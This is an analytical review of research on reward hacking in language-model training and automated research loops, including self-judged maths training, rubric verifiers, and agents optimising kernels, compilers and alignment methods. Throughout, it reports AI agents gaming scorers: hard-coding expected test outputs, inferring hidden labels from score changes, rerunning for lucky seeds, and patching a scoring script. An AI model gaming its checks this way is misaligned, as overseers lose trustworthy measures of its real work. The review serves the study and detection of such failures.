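Zhou's self-play experiment, which trained a model on its own judgments, comes from a single-author preprint of July 2026, so the findings need replication. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Two such rounds raised the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

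The pass rate $P$ combines right answers that the judge accepts with wrong ones that it also accepts. If $A$ is accuracy, $T$ the share of right answers accepted and $F$ the share of wrong answers accepted (the false-positive rate), then

$$P = A\,T + (1-A)\,F$$

At the start, the overall acceptance rate was $0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.716$. More than 70% of the accepted answers were wrong, so the first round of training could reward many persuasive mistakes. In one run, training raised $F$, the share of wrong answers accepted, from 0.651 to 0.906.

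The equation also limits the gap between pass rate and accuracy to $1 - A$. Zhou measured the gap of 0.74 in a setup that deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the generator from reasoning before it answered. In a similar test that allowed reasoning, accuracy was about 0.84 and the gap was only 0.086.

The experiment still gives good evidence that the generator learned something. Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a subset of 128 problems, even though the number of wrong answers barely changed. The judge was the same, so the answers must have become more convincing. The wrong answers that fooled the judge had tidy structure and bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average, although one might expect longer ones from judges' known biases.

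When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same data and training method, accuracy rose by three points and the gap hardly changed. So the judge's reward caused the inflation, and the model had learned the wrong thing from it.

Judges that took no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. Llama-3.1-8B went from accepting 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%. An ensemble that passed an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the errors in one run, up from 44%, and the average over three runs was 65%. Using the ensemble's verdict as the reward didn't help, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once.

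The result is not inevitable, however. With Gemma as both generator and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation and two did not.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou found a remedy that works without giving the judge the correct answer. When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this false-positive rate to 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate's answer in both cases, and the test used the same 128-problem subset.

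A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7%. The version of the judge used as a training reward solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs.

The remedy needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, answering first made a judge with 1.7 billion weights slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It helped a judge with 8 billion weights. When that judge picked from sixteen programs, the gap between its approval and the real pass rate fell from 0.378 to 0.227. The remedy also needs answers that either match or don't, which rules out tasks like essay writing, since two good essays about school uniforms may have no sentence in common.

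The remedy did not make the generator better at mathematics either. Its accuracy stayed roughly flat when the judge that answered first supplied the reward. The judge in this experiment could already solve 93% of the problems, so a designer might do better to train the generator on the judge's solutions than on its verdicts.

### A late collapse

Self-judging at first looks much safer in another study, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B base model on GSM8K by asking an evaluator a general question about each solution, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability that the evaluator would reply yes. The model was its own evaluator, so the evaluator changed during training too. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the correct answers.

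With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and repeated statements of the final result. Adding three frozen evaluators from other model families smoothed the reward curve but did not prevent the collapse.

When 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the correct answer, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Each training batch held 96 prompts, so 1% is about one known answer per batch. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. Another plausible reason is that formulaic phrases get little reward on those prompts, so using them is less reliable overall.

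The late collapse complicates Zhou's conclusion that accurate models are fairly safe from this kind of hacking. A model with 90% accuracy can have a gap of at most 10 points, but that limit rises if its accuracy falls. Accuracy hardly changed in Zhou's runs, which lasted two to five rounds. In the longer run by Rentschler and Roberts, accuracy did fall, and a check early in training would have missed the problem.

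A generator fails even more directly when it grades its own output and receives that grade as its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. On a summarization task, the Llama model's reward approached 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. A model rewarded for the overlap itself reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

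Africa and Ting included a third group that graded itself in the same way but received the true score as its reward. It still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. So some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from letting the model set its own reward. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on arithmetic but got 75% of the answers right, so a model can hack its reward and still do a fair amount of the task.

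### When the rubric is at fault

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers increasingly grade them with rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier credits it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

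This score can be wrong because the verifier misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models not used in training graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

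They measured verifier failure as the share, by weight, of criteria the verifier had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistakes were much the same. Both gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for claims the answer only implied, and for being on roughly the right topic.

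Rubric failure occurs when the verifier applies the criteria well and the answers still get worse. In the medical run with the strong verifier, a panel of judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

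The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. With those weights, the rise adds roughly 13 points to the score and the fall subtracts only about 0.2. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than every way it might mislead.

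The judges who worked without a rubric were also language models, and their main criticism of the trained model's answers was length. Some judges rate long answers lower, which may account for part of their preference for the original model. Incorrect claims also became more common in the trained model's answers, though longer answers have more room for them. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts on individual criteria, so the check gives less support to the panel's overall preferences. They also ran each configuration only once and describe their account of the rubrics as correlational.

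### How much better scorers help

Many of the scorers in these experiments were small or cheap, and better ones reduced the damage. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with larger reward models. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, overall quality, as rated by judges without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weaker verifier, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger one. Zhou's headline numbers therefore don't show that training on a judge's verdicts always fails.

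But a larger or generally more capable judge didn't reliably fix the problem. A judge with 14 billion weights from the same family still accepted 77% of the wrong answers that Zhou's 4-billion-weight model had learned to write. Making the original judge answer first helped far more. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test of judges, yet training with it produced better models. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a scorer will work once a generator trains against it.

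Whether score and quality diverge also depends on whether the model finds a flaw in the scorer during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for planting known biases in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments of this kind, in which models began exploiting six of eight planted biases after between 68 and 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to find biases less closely tied to the task. A short training run may therefore make a scorer look sounder than it is.

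A stronger scorer can also make hacking harder to see. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models learned to exploit ordinary judges of every size. Judges that reasoned before grading seemed to do better, but the models trained on their verdicts wrote answers that also fooled the gold judge, which was meant to measure true quality. These models reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark. When the training judge and the gold judge share a weakness, the gap between their scores can stay small while quality falls.

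Developers can instead keep updating the scorer. If they split training into $k$ stages and retrain the reward model on new judgments at each stage, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts an extra true reward of $b\,d\ln k$. The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage, and the paper didn't test it. The retraining doesn't change the regressional effect. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. Their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesizes that a generator and an evaluator that adapt to each other may come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

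Even a scorer that checks every answer correctly can reward the wrong thing. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the generator's prompt during training and rewarded it for giving that answer. At test time they put in a random answer instead, and the model tended to argue for it. Training had given the same reward for solving a problem as for justifying the answer in the prompt. When the researchers instead based the reward on an evaluator's judgment of whether the reasoning led logically from the question to an answer, the trained model got over 80% of these misleading test problems right.

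## Reward hacking in loops whose model is never retrained

Training changed the weights of Zhou's model, which is how it learned to convince its judge. Many loops, including Autoresearch, never change their model's weights, but their outputs can still drift towards whatever the scorer rewards. The drift comes from what the loop carries over between cycles.

### How a fixed model adapts to its scorer

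A language model's output depends on its weights $\theta$, the task $x$ and its context, meaning all the other text it reads before it writes. Let $c_t$ be the context in cycle $t$, $y_t$ the output, and $s_t$ the scorer's response, which may be a grade, a comment or an error message. Then

$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = f(c_t, y_t, s_t)$$

where $f$ is the loop's rule for what to carry over. The weights are the same in every cycle, but the probabilities of different outputs shift whenever the context does.

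The scorer can influence the context in two ways. First, the essay loop may paste the judge's comments into the next prompt. If those comments request more statistics, the drafting model will probably add some, just as it would follow any other request. Second, the judge's scores determine which draft gets revised, even if the model never sees a grade or a comment. If the judge gives higher scores to essays with statistics, the winning draft will tend to contain them, and most revisions of that draft will keep them. After several cycles, the essay may be full of statistics.

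In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues named two processes by which feedback can produce reward hacking in context. In output-refinement, the model uses feedback to revise its earlier output. In policy-refinement, feedback changes how the model approaches the task. For example, an agent paying a bill might get an error because the account is empty, then move money from a savings account without asking. The error only reported a problem, but the agent broke an unwritten rule to solve it.

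Their experiments included a loop that rewrote tweets to get more engagement. Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) report in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that the tweets also became more toxic, according to simulated users. The toxicity was a side effect on a second goal, and the engagement may have been real. Jane Pan's group asked whether a score could also diverge from the quality it was supposed to measure.

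### Essays that improved only for one judge

Jane Pan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. One copy of the model graded a college application essay out of ten and gave advice, and another copy rewrote the essay. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays. The loop kept every rewrite instead of selecting among candidates, so the grades could affect the essays only through the context. Human readers with a background in the humanities graded the essays using the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same series.

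With GPT-3.5, the judge's overall grades rose and then leveled off, while the human grades fell at the last rewrite. For grammar and punctuation, both the judge's and the human grades kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human grades stopped improving after one rewrite or got worse. The gap between the judge's grades and the human grades was smaller with GPT-4, and human readers also rated its later essays higher. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though they compared only two models.

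They also had a fresh copy of the GPT-3.5 judge grade each essay without the earlier conversation in its context. Its grades stayed close to the human ones. This fits poorly with their explanation that the author and judge shared blind spots, since the fresh copy had them too. It seems more likely that the conversation changed how the judge graded, perhaps because a judge gives a higher mark when the conversation shows that its advice was followed. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the judge was frozen and the answers changed.

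Grades diverged when the author and the judge both saw one earlier round, and diverged more when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Sharing a context therefore seemed to matter more than having a long one. But a judge that sees three rounds can still see its advice being followed, so the mechanism I suggested can't fully explain the divergence either. With only 23 essays per setting, a smaller gap may also have gone undetected.

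Grading each version in a fresh context is a cheap precaution, and in this experiment it removed most of the inflation.

### Faster kernels that did not speed up training

When a loop generates many candidates and builds on the best, selection adds a second source of pressure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), by researchers at Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, measured the result on two kinds of programming task. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5, and each run lasted 100 steps. At each step the agent edited the code, saw a score and chose which version to develop next. The researchers also scored the code on more realistic work but hid that score from the agent.

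The first set was 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which the agent speeds up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed when run alone. For the hidden score, the researchers put the kernel into a program that trains a full model and measured how fast the training ran. The second set was ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the hidden score came from the full set of test cases.

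The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. By that rule, 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs were hacks. These figures include both ordinary runs and runs in which the agent periodically reviewed its own history for signs of hacking. For the ordinary runs alone, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%.

| When the agent reviewed its history | KernelBench hacking rate | ALE-Bench hacking rate |
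|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The benefit of reviewing 15% of steps may be partly luck, since there is no obvious reason it should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Reviewing each new best score helped on one benchmark and coincided with much more hacking on the other.

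The rule also catches some honest work. If a kernel takes up a share $p$ of the training time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a kernel takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed cuts that time by only 1%. A small timing error could hide that gain, and the run would wrongly count as a hack. On ALE-Bench, the winner's curse could produce many of the apparent hacks, because the program that scores best out of many on a few test cases is often just lucky. Other kernels did exploit the narrow test, for instance by working only for certain input sizes.

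The researchers also reported a rise from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100 on KernelBench. In the abstract they call these figures hacking rates. In the body they describe them as the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain. The two measures differ. If a share $a$ of tasks gained only on the visible score, $b$ only on the hidden score and $c$ on both, then the gap is

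$$(a + c) - (b + c) = a - b$$

while the hacking rate is $a$. The gap can therefore be smaller than the hacking rate, which may be why it stood at 57.8% at the end of runs with a much higher hacking rate.

The gap can widen even if later gains are no more likely to be hollow than earlier ones. If two thirds of visible gains are hollow at every step, and the share of tasks with a visible gain rises from 40% at step 10 to 87% at step 100, the gap grows from about 27 to 58 points. The researchers think that early steps capture most of the real improvements and later steps increasingly select exploits. They may be right, but testing this requires knowing the share of visible gains that are hollow at each step.

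### What the revision changed

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) later replaced the main text with a new experiment and moved the original study to an appendix. The new benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Agents receive a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query.

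Zhao and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no label with a gap, the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly all agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Weaker models had larger gaps. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

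The revised results on longer searches are weaker evidence than the earlier jump from 26.4% to 57.8%. More steps did not reliably close the gap, and in some setups the gap grew, especially in the worst runs. With Autoresearch, which always returns to the best version so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat.

Selection can reject the better program. In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests instead of compiling anything. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

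Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking. But a database with working features is better than no database, so quality had improved, though by less than the score. Some gap would appear even without optimization. If each feature works 95% of the time and a hidden test needs four of them, about 81% of hidden tests pass, 14 points below the rate for a single feature.

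A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision is another example. Its developers never optimized it against SpecBench, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The test suite used in its development checked only valid programs.

Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Better tests seem to help when the agent could do the work but had no signal to do it, and to help less when the work is too hard.

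### Nine researchers and one test set

Anthropic has published two studies in which agents act as automated researchers. The agents invent training methods, try them on other models and read the resulting scores, while their own weights stay fixed. The methods are the candidates, and the agents' shared notes and code are part of the carried state.

In the first study, from spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered,

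$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is 60% accurate, a student trained on true labels 80% and the student in question 75%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. Both scores come from test data that the agents didn't train on, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search.

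They therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding datasets, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding for the best method. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

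A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems produced a gain of 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used in that trial as the most effective, but in the full account it is one of several top methods and scored 0.78 on the chat data. Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted the strong model's preferences too crudely, so the trial is weak evidence about the other methods.

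The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some used patterns in the data that happened to predict the labels. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, picked lucky random seeds, or worked out hidden labels from changes in the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

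Some of the shortcuts for mathematics and coding problems also worked on harder or newer problems of the same kind. A check on held-out data can therefore miss a hack if those data contain the same pattern as the data the loop used. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed part of that advice. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours.

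For each failure, the agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each benchmark was the trained model's improvement over the untrained model, divided by the improvement needed for a perfect result. The loop combined these scores with a geometric mean, the $k$th root of the product of $k$ numbers. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method could not make up for failing one benchmark by excelling at the others.

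The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test examples. They submitted trained models, not predictions, and a separate program scored them. Before scoring, another model read each method's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data. Chen and colleagues also withheld all information about a further benchmark from the agents.

The top method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also did better in almost all the audits with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to stage conversations with another and grade its behavior. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

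Beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test, and some of the withheld benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the withheld test used new games from the same collection. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is processing, the withheld test differed more, using an agent with tools instead of plain text.

Alongside these improvements, scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within its margin of error, but a fall in all ten suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. A search that optimizes one score can lower another by as much as the check on it allows.

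A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same training, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure. The true number may be higher, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Luck also affects honest comparisons. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, the top one would still score about 2.6 standard errors above their common true value. The people also had no chance to refine their ideas.

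### Why the two studies had different outcomes

The second study had more consistent transfer, and its production trial looked more successful. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on the Petri audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But a method had to meet different requirements in the two studies.

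| | Weak-to-strong study | Study of ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents optimized | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
| What they submitted | Predictions on the test data | A trained model |
| Transfer test | Share of the performance gap recovered on mathematics and coding | Improvement over the untrained model on a withheld benchmark |
| Production trial | A method found on small models, applied to Claude Sonnet 4 | Data developed on the early Claude Opus 4.8 itself |
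| How the trial measured success | A held-out evaluation | The same kind of audit that the agent optimized |

The production results are especially hard to compare. In the first study, a method had to work on a model it wasn't designed for. In the second, the agent tried more than 50 solutions on the model being tested and received audit scores along the way. The 65% is therefore an optimized score, and some of it may come from fitting the audit's scoring criteria.

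The breadth of the score probably explains part of the better transfer on small models, since optimizing a single benchmark failed to generalize within the second study too. The second study also used a newer model for its agents, stricter checks and problems with a large literature of known remedies. These all changed together, and no experiment has yet shown how much each contributed.

### A lineage of agents that hacked less

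*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites the code of a research agent. Reward hacking became less common as the loop went on, although nobody had asked for that. This result seems to contradict earlier work by the same group, Weco.

AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task within a fixed budget, guided by a public score, and returns one solution. The system then scores that solution on private data the agent never sees. The agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

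In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades and proposes a rewrite of the best research agent so far. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. The language models stayed fixed, and only the code around the inner model changed. Over eight days, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the starting agent and the best agents after steps 47 and 85 on benchmarks that were not used for selection. They compared these agents with one that Weco's staff had developed over two years. They measured hacking on kernel tasks, which were also not used for selection.

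| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench | Hacking rate on kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% | 55% |
| Step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% | 39% |
| Step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% | 32% |
| Weco's own agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% | 39% |

Higher scores are better on the four benchmarks, which cover contest problems, machine learning and weather forecasting. A kernel counted as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast on its own and then either crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup there. The earlier study used a different rule and runs of 100 steps instead of 20, so these rates can't be compared with its 73.8%.

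Separating the public score from the private one plausibly explains the decline. An agent whose solutions are tuned to the public score tends to get a poor private grade, so the outer loop rejects it. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score. The loop that chose the fake C compiler lacked this protection because it selected on the visible tests. Nobody optimized AIDE² for less hacking on kernels, but its grade favored agents whose gains held up on unseen data.

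Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites reduced the hacking. One possible cause is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that a private test would decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. The agent also explored several strategies instead of always improving the current best solution, and it read short summaries instead of its full history. The researchers ruled out one apparent safeguard, a penalty for scores far from those of other leading solutions, because replaying past runs showed that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

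The size of the decline is also uncertain. The kernel test had 38 cases, so the decline was from 21 hacks to 12, and the final agent beat Weco's own agent by only three cases. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a fall at least this large roughly one time in thirty. They may not be independent, because the same kernel can appear in more than one training program. The rate could also fall if fewer kernels passed the 1.02 threshold, since a kernel with no visible gain can't count as a hack. The figures come from a single lineage, though two further runs also produced accepted rewrites.

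The outer loop selects on the private grade, so the agents can be optimized for that grade too. The gains on the four outside benchmarks make it unlikely that the agents only learned to suit it. But one accepted change altered the scoring itself. A flaw in one task's private scoring script made the whole evaluation crash if a single test case failed, and the final agent added a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues see this as a repair, and it does look like one. Still, part of the rise in the grade may have come from fewer crashes in the scorer, and the patch shows that the agent's code could affect a score that was supposed to be out of its reach.

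## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Srikanth and colleagues could credit AIDE² with real progress only because they tested its agents on benchmarks that played no part in selection. The rising grade alone could have come from lucky scores, selection or a better agent. A few changes to a loop, or to how people measure its outputs, can distinguish these causes.

### Whether the system changed

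The table shows what each of three explanations predicts if it alone accounts for the whole improvement. In most runs more than one applies, so the results usually fall between the predictions.

| Intervention | The scorer overrated the winners | Selection found better outputs | The system changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the kept outputs afresh | The score falls back | The score holds | The score holds |
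| Run a frozen generator with the same number of candidates | It matches the full loop | It matches the full loop | It falls short of the full loop |
| Keep candidates at random | The rise disappears | The rise disappears | Some of the rise may remain |
| Switch selection off and sample once on fresh tasks | No gain | No gain | The later version scores higher |

Fresh scoring takes the least effort of these tests, and it removes the luck in the winner's first grade. The tester has to use the second grade even when it is lower, because keeping the higher of the two would let the luck back in. The test misses any error that the scorer repeats, such as a bias toward long essays, and a program that stores old grades may return the same number without scoring again. A new grade can also differ for reasons other than luck, such as a change in what the scorer is shown. In the essay study by Jane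 Pan and colleagues, the GPT-3.5 judge graded more like the human readers when it couldn't see the earlier conversation.

The frozen comparison runs a second copy of the loop with its weights, prompts and notes locked at their starting values. If the original loop builds on its winning drafts, the frozen copy must too, or the gap between the two loops will include progress that accumulated in the draft.

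The two copies also need equal sampling, which is harder to arrange than equal numbers of cycles. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three open-source programs that use language models to evolve code, and allowed each program 100 iterations per run. The amount of work per iteration still differed, because GEPA ran about 6 to 11 evaluations in each iteration and ShinkaEvolve made a dozen extra model calls every ten iterations to review its progress. Sampling could easily become unequal in the same way when a frozen generator runs beside one that has learned to make more attempts per cycle.

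Keeping candidates at random removes the scorer's influence but leaves the rest of the loop running. The tester should keep the same number of candidates as the scorer did and chart the scores of those kept, because the best score so far rises under any rule. In the planning experiment, the unfiltered model trained on about eleven times as many traces as the filtered one, so a random draw the size of the filtered set would have made a cleaner comparison. A rise under random keeping doesn't prove learning, since an unchanged generator may improve most drafts it revises. If a frozen generator with random keeping shows the same rise, ordinary revision explains it.

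The most direct test of learning is to sample each version of the system once on each of a set of fresh tasks, but this requires many tasks. With 200 tasks, independent attempts and a success rate near 50%, the difference between the versions' success rates has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of that size.

An agent may also have learned to write ten drafts privately and submit the best. That counts as learning, because its behavior on new tasks has changed, but some of the improvement comes from selection inside the agent. Giving the earlier and later versions the same computing budget shows how much of the gain depends on extra attempts. If the loop's own judge grades the new tasks, the later version may only have become better at getting high scores from that judge.

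### Whether quality rose

| Intervention | Quality rose | Only the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a held-out check | The check improves along with the score | The check stays flat or falls |
| Replace the scorer midway | The new scorer also prefers the later outputs | The new scorer sees little or no improvement |
| Move to other tasks or models | At least part of the gain usually carries over | The gain usually disappears |

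A held-out check works only if it measures what people want and has different weaknesses from the scorer. An accuracy check hidden from the loop exposed the failure of Zhou's self-trained judge. A second language model might have missed it, since other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. Human raters may expect later versions to be better, so the tester should shuffle the outputs and hide which cycle each came from. A check can also miss real progress, as when a faster kernel saves too little total training time to measure.

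Replacing the scorer midway shows what the loop has been optimizing. Suppose the first scorer rewards statistics in essays and the second neither rewards nor penalizes them. At the switch, the second scorer grades both the starting essay and the current one. These grades are its most useful, because the loop has not yet optimized the essays for it. If the statistics gradually disappear as the run continues under the second scorer, they were probably there because the first scorer rewarded them. A parallel run that keeps the first scorer can rule out that they were disappearing anyway.

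If the two judges share a bias, switching between them won't reveal it. The second judge may also give a real improvement a low score. Patterns that the first scorer rewarded can persist after it is replaced, especially if training has built them into the weights. A rising score after the switch is no better evidence of quality than the rise before it, because the loop is now optimizing for the second judge.

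Testing a gain on other tasks or models shows how general it is. If a loop carries over written advice, for example, a tester can give that advice to a different model. A gain that doesn't transfer may still be real. The disk-space models learned a real skill that didn't improve their general programming. Successful transfer can also mislead, because the other tasks may contain the same shortcut, as happened with some methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found.

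### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A loop starts from one essay, which a judge scores at 6.0 out of 10 on average over many gradings. In each cycle, a model writes ten revisions of the best essay so far and updates a file of writing advice based on the essays that won. After twenty cycles, the best score is 8.0. All figures are averages over many repeats of the experiment, so they don't depend on one lucky run.

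When they grade the final essays again, the average is 7.6. They also run a frozen version that has the same starting essay and number of revisions, but its advice file is empty and locked. Its final essays average 7.1 when graded again.

| Source of the rise | Calculation | Points from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the grading | 8.0 − 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Selection among revisions | 7.1 − 6.0 | 1.1 |
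| Change in the system | 7.6 − 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.0 − 6.0 | 2.0 |

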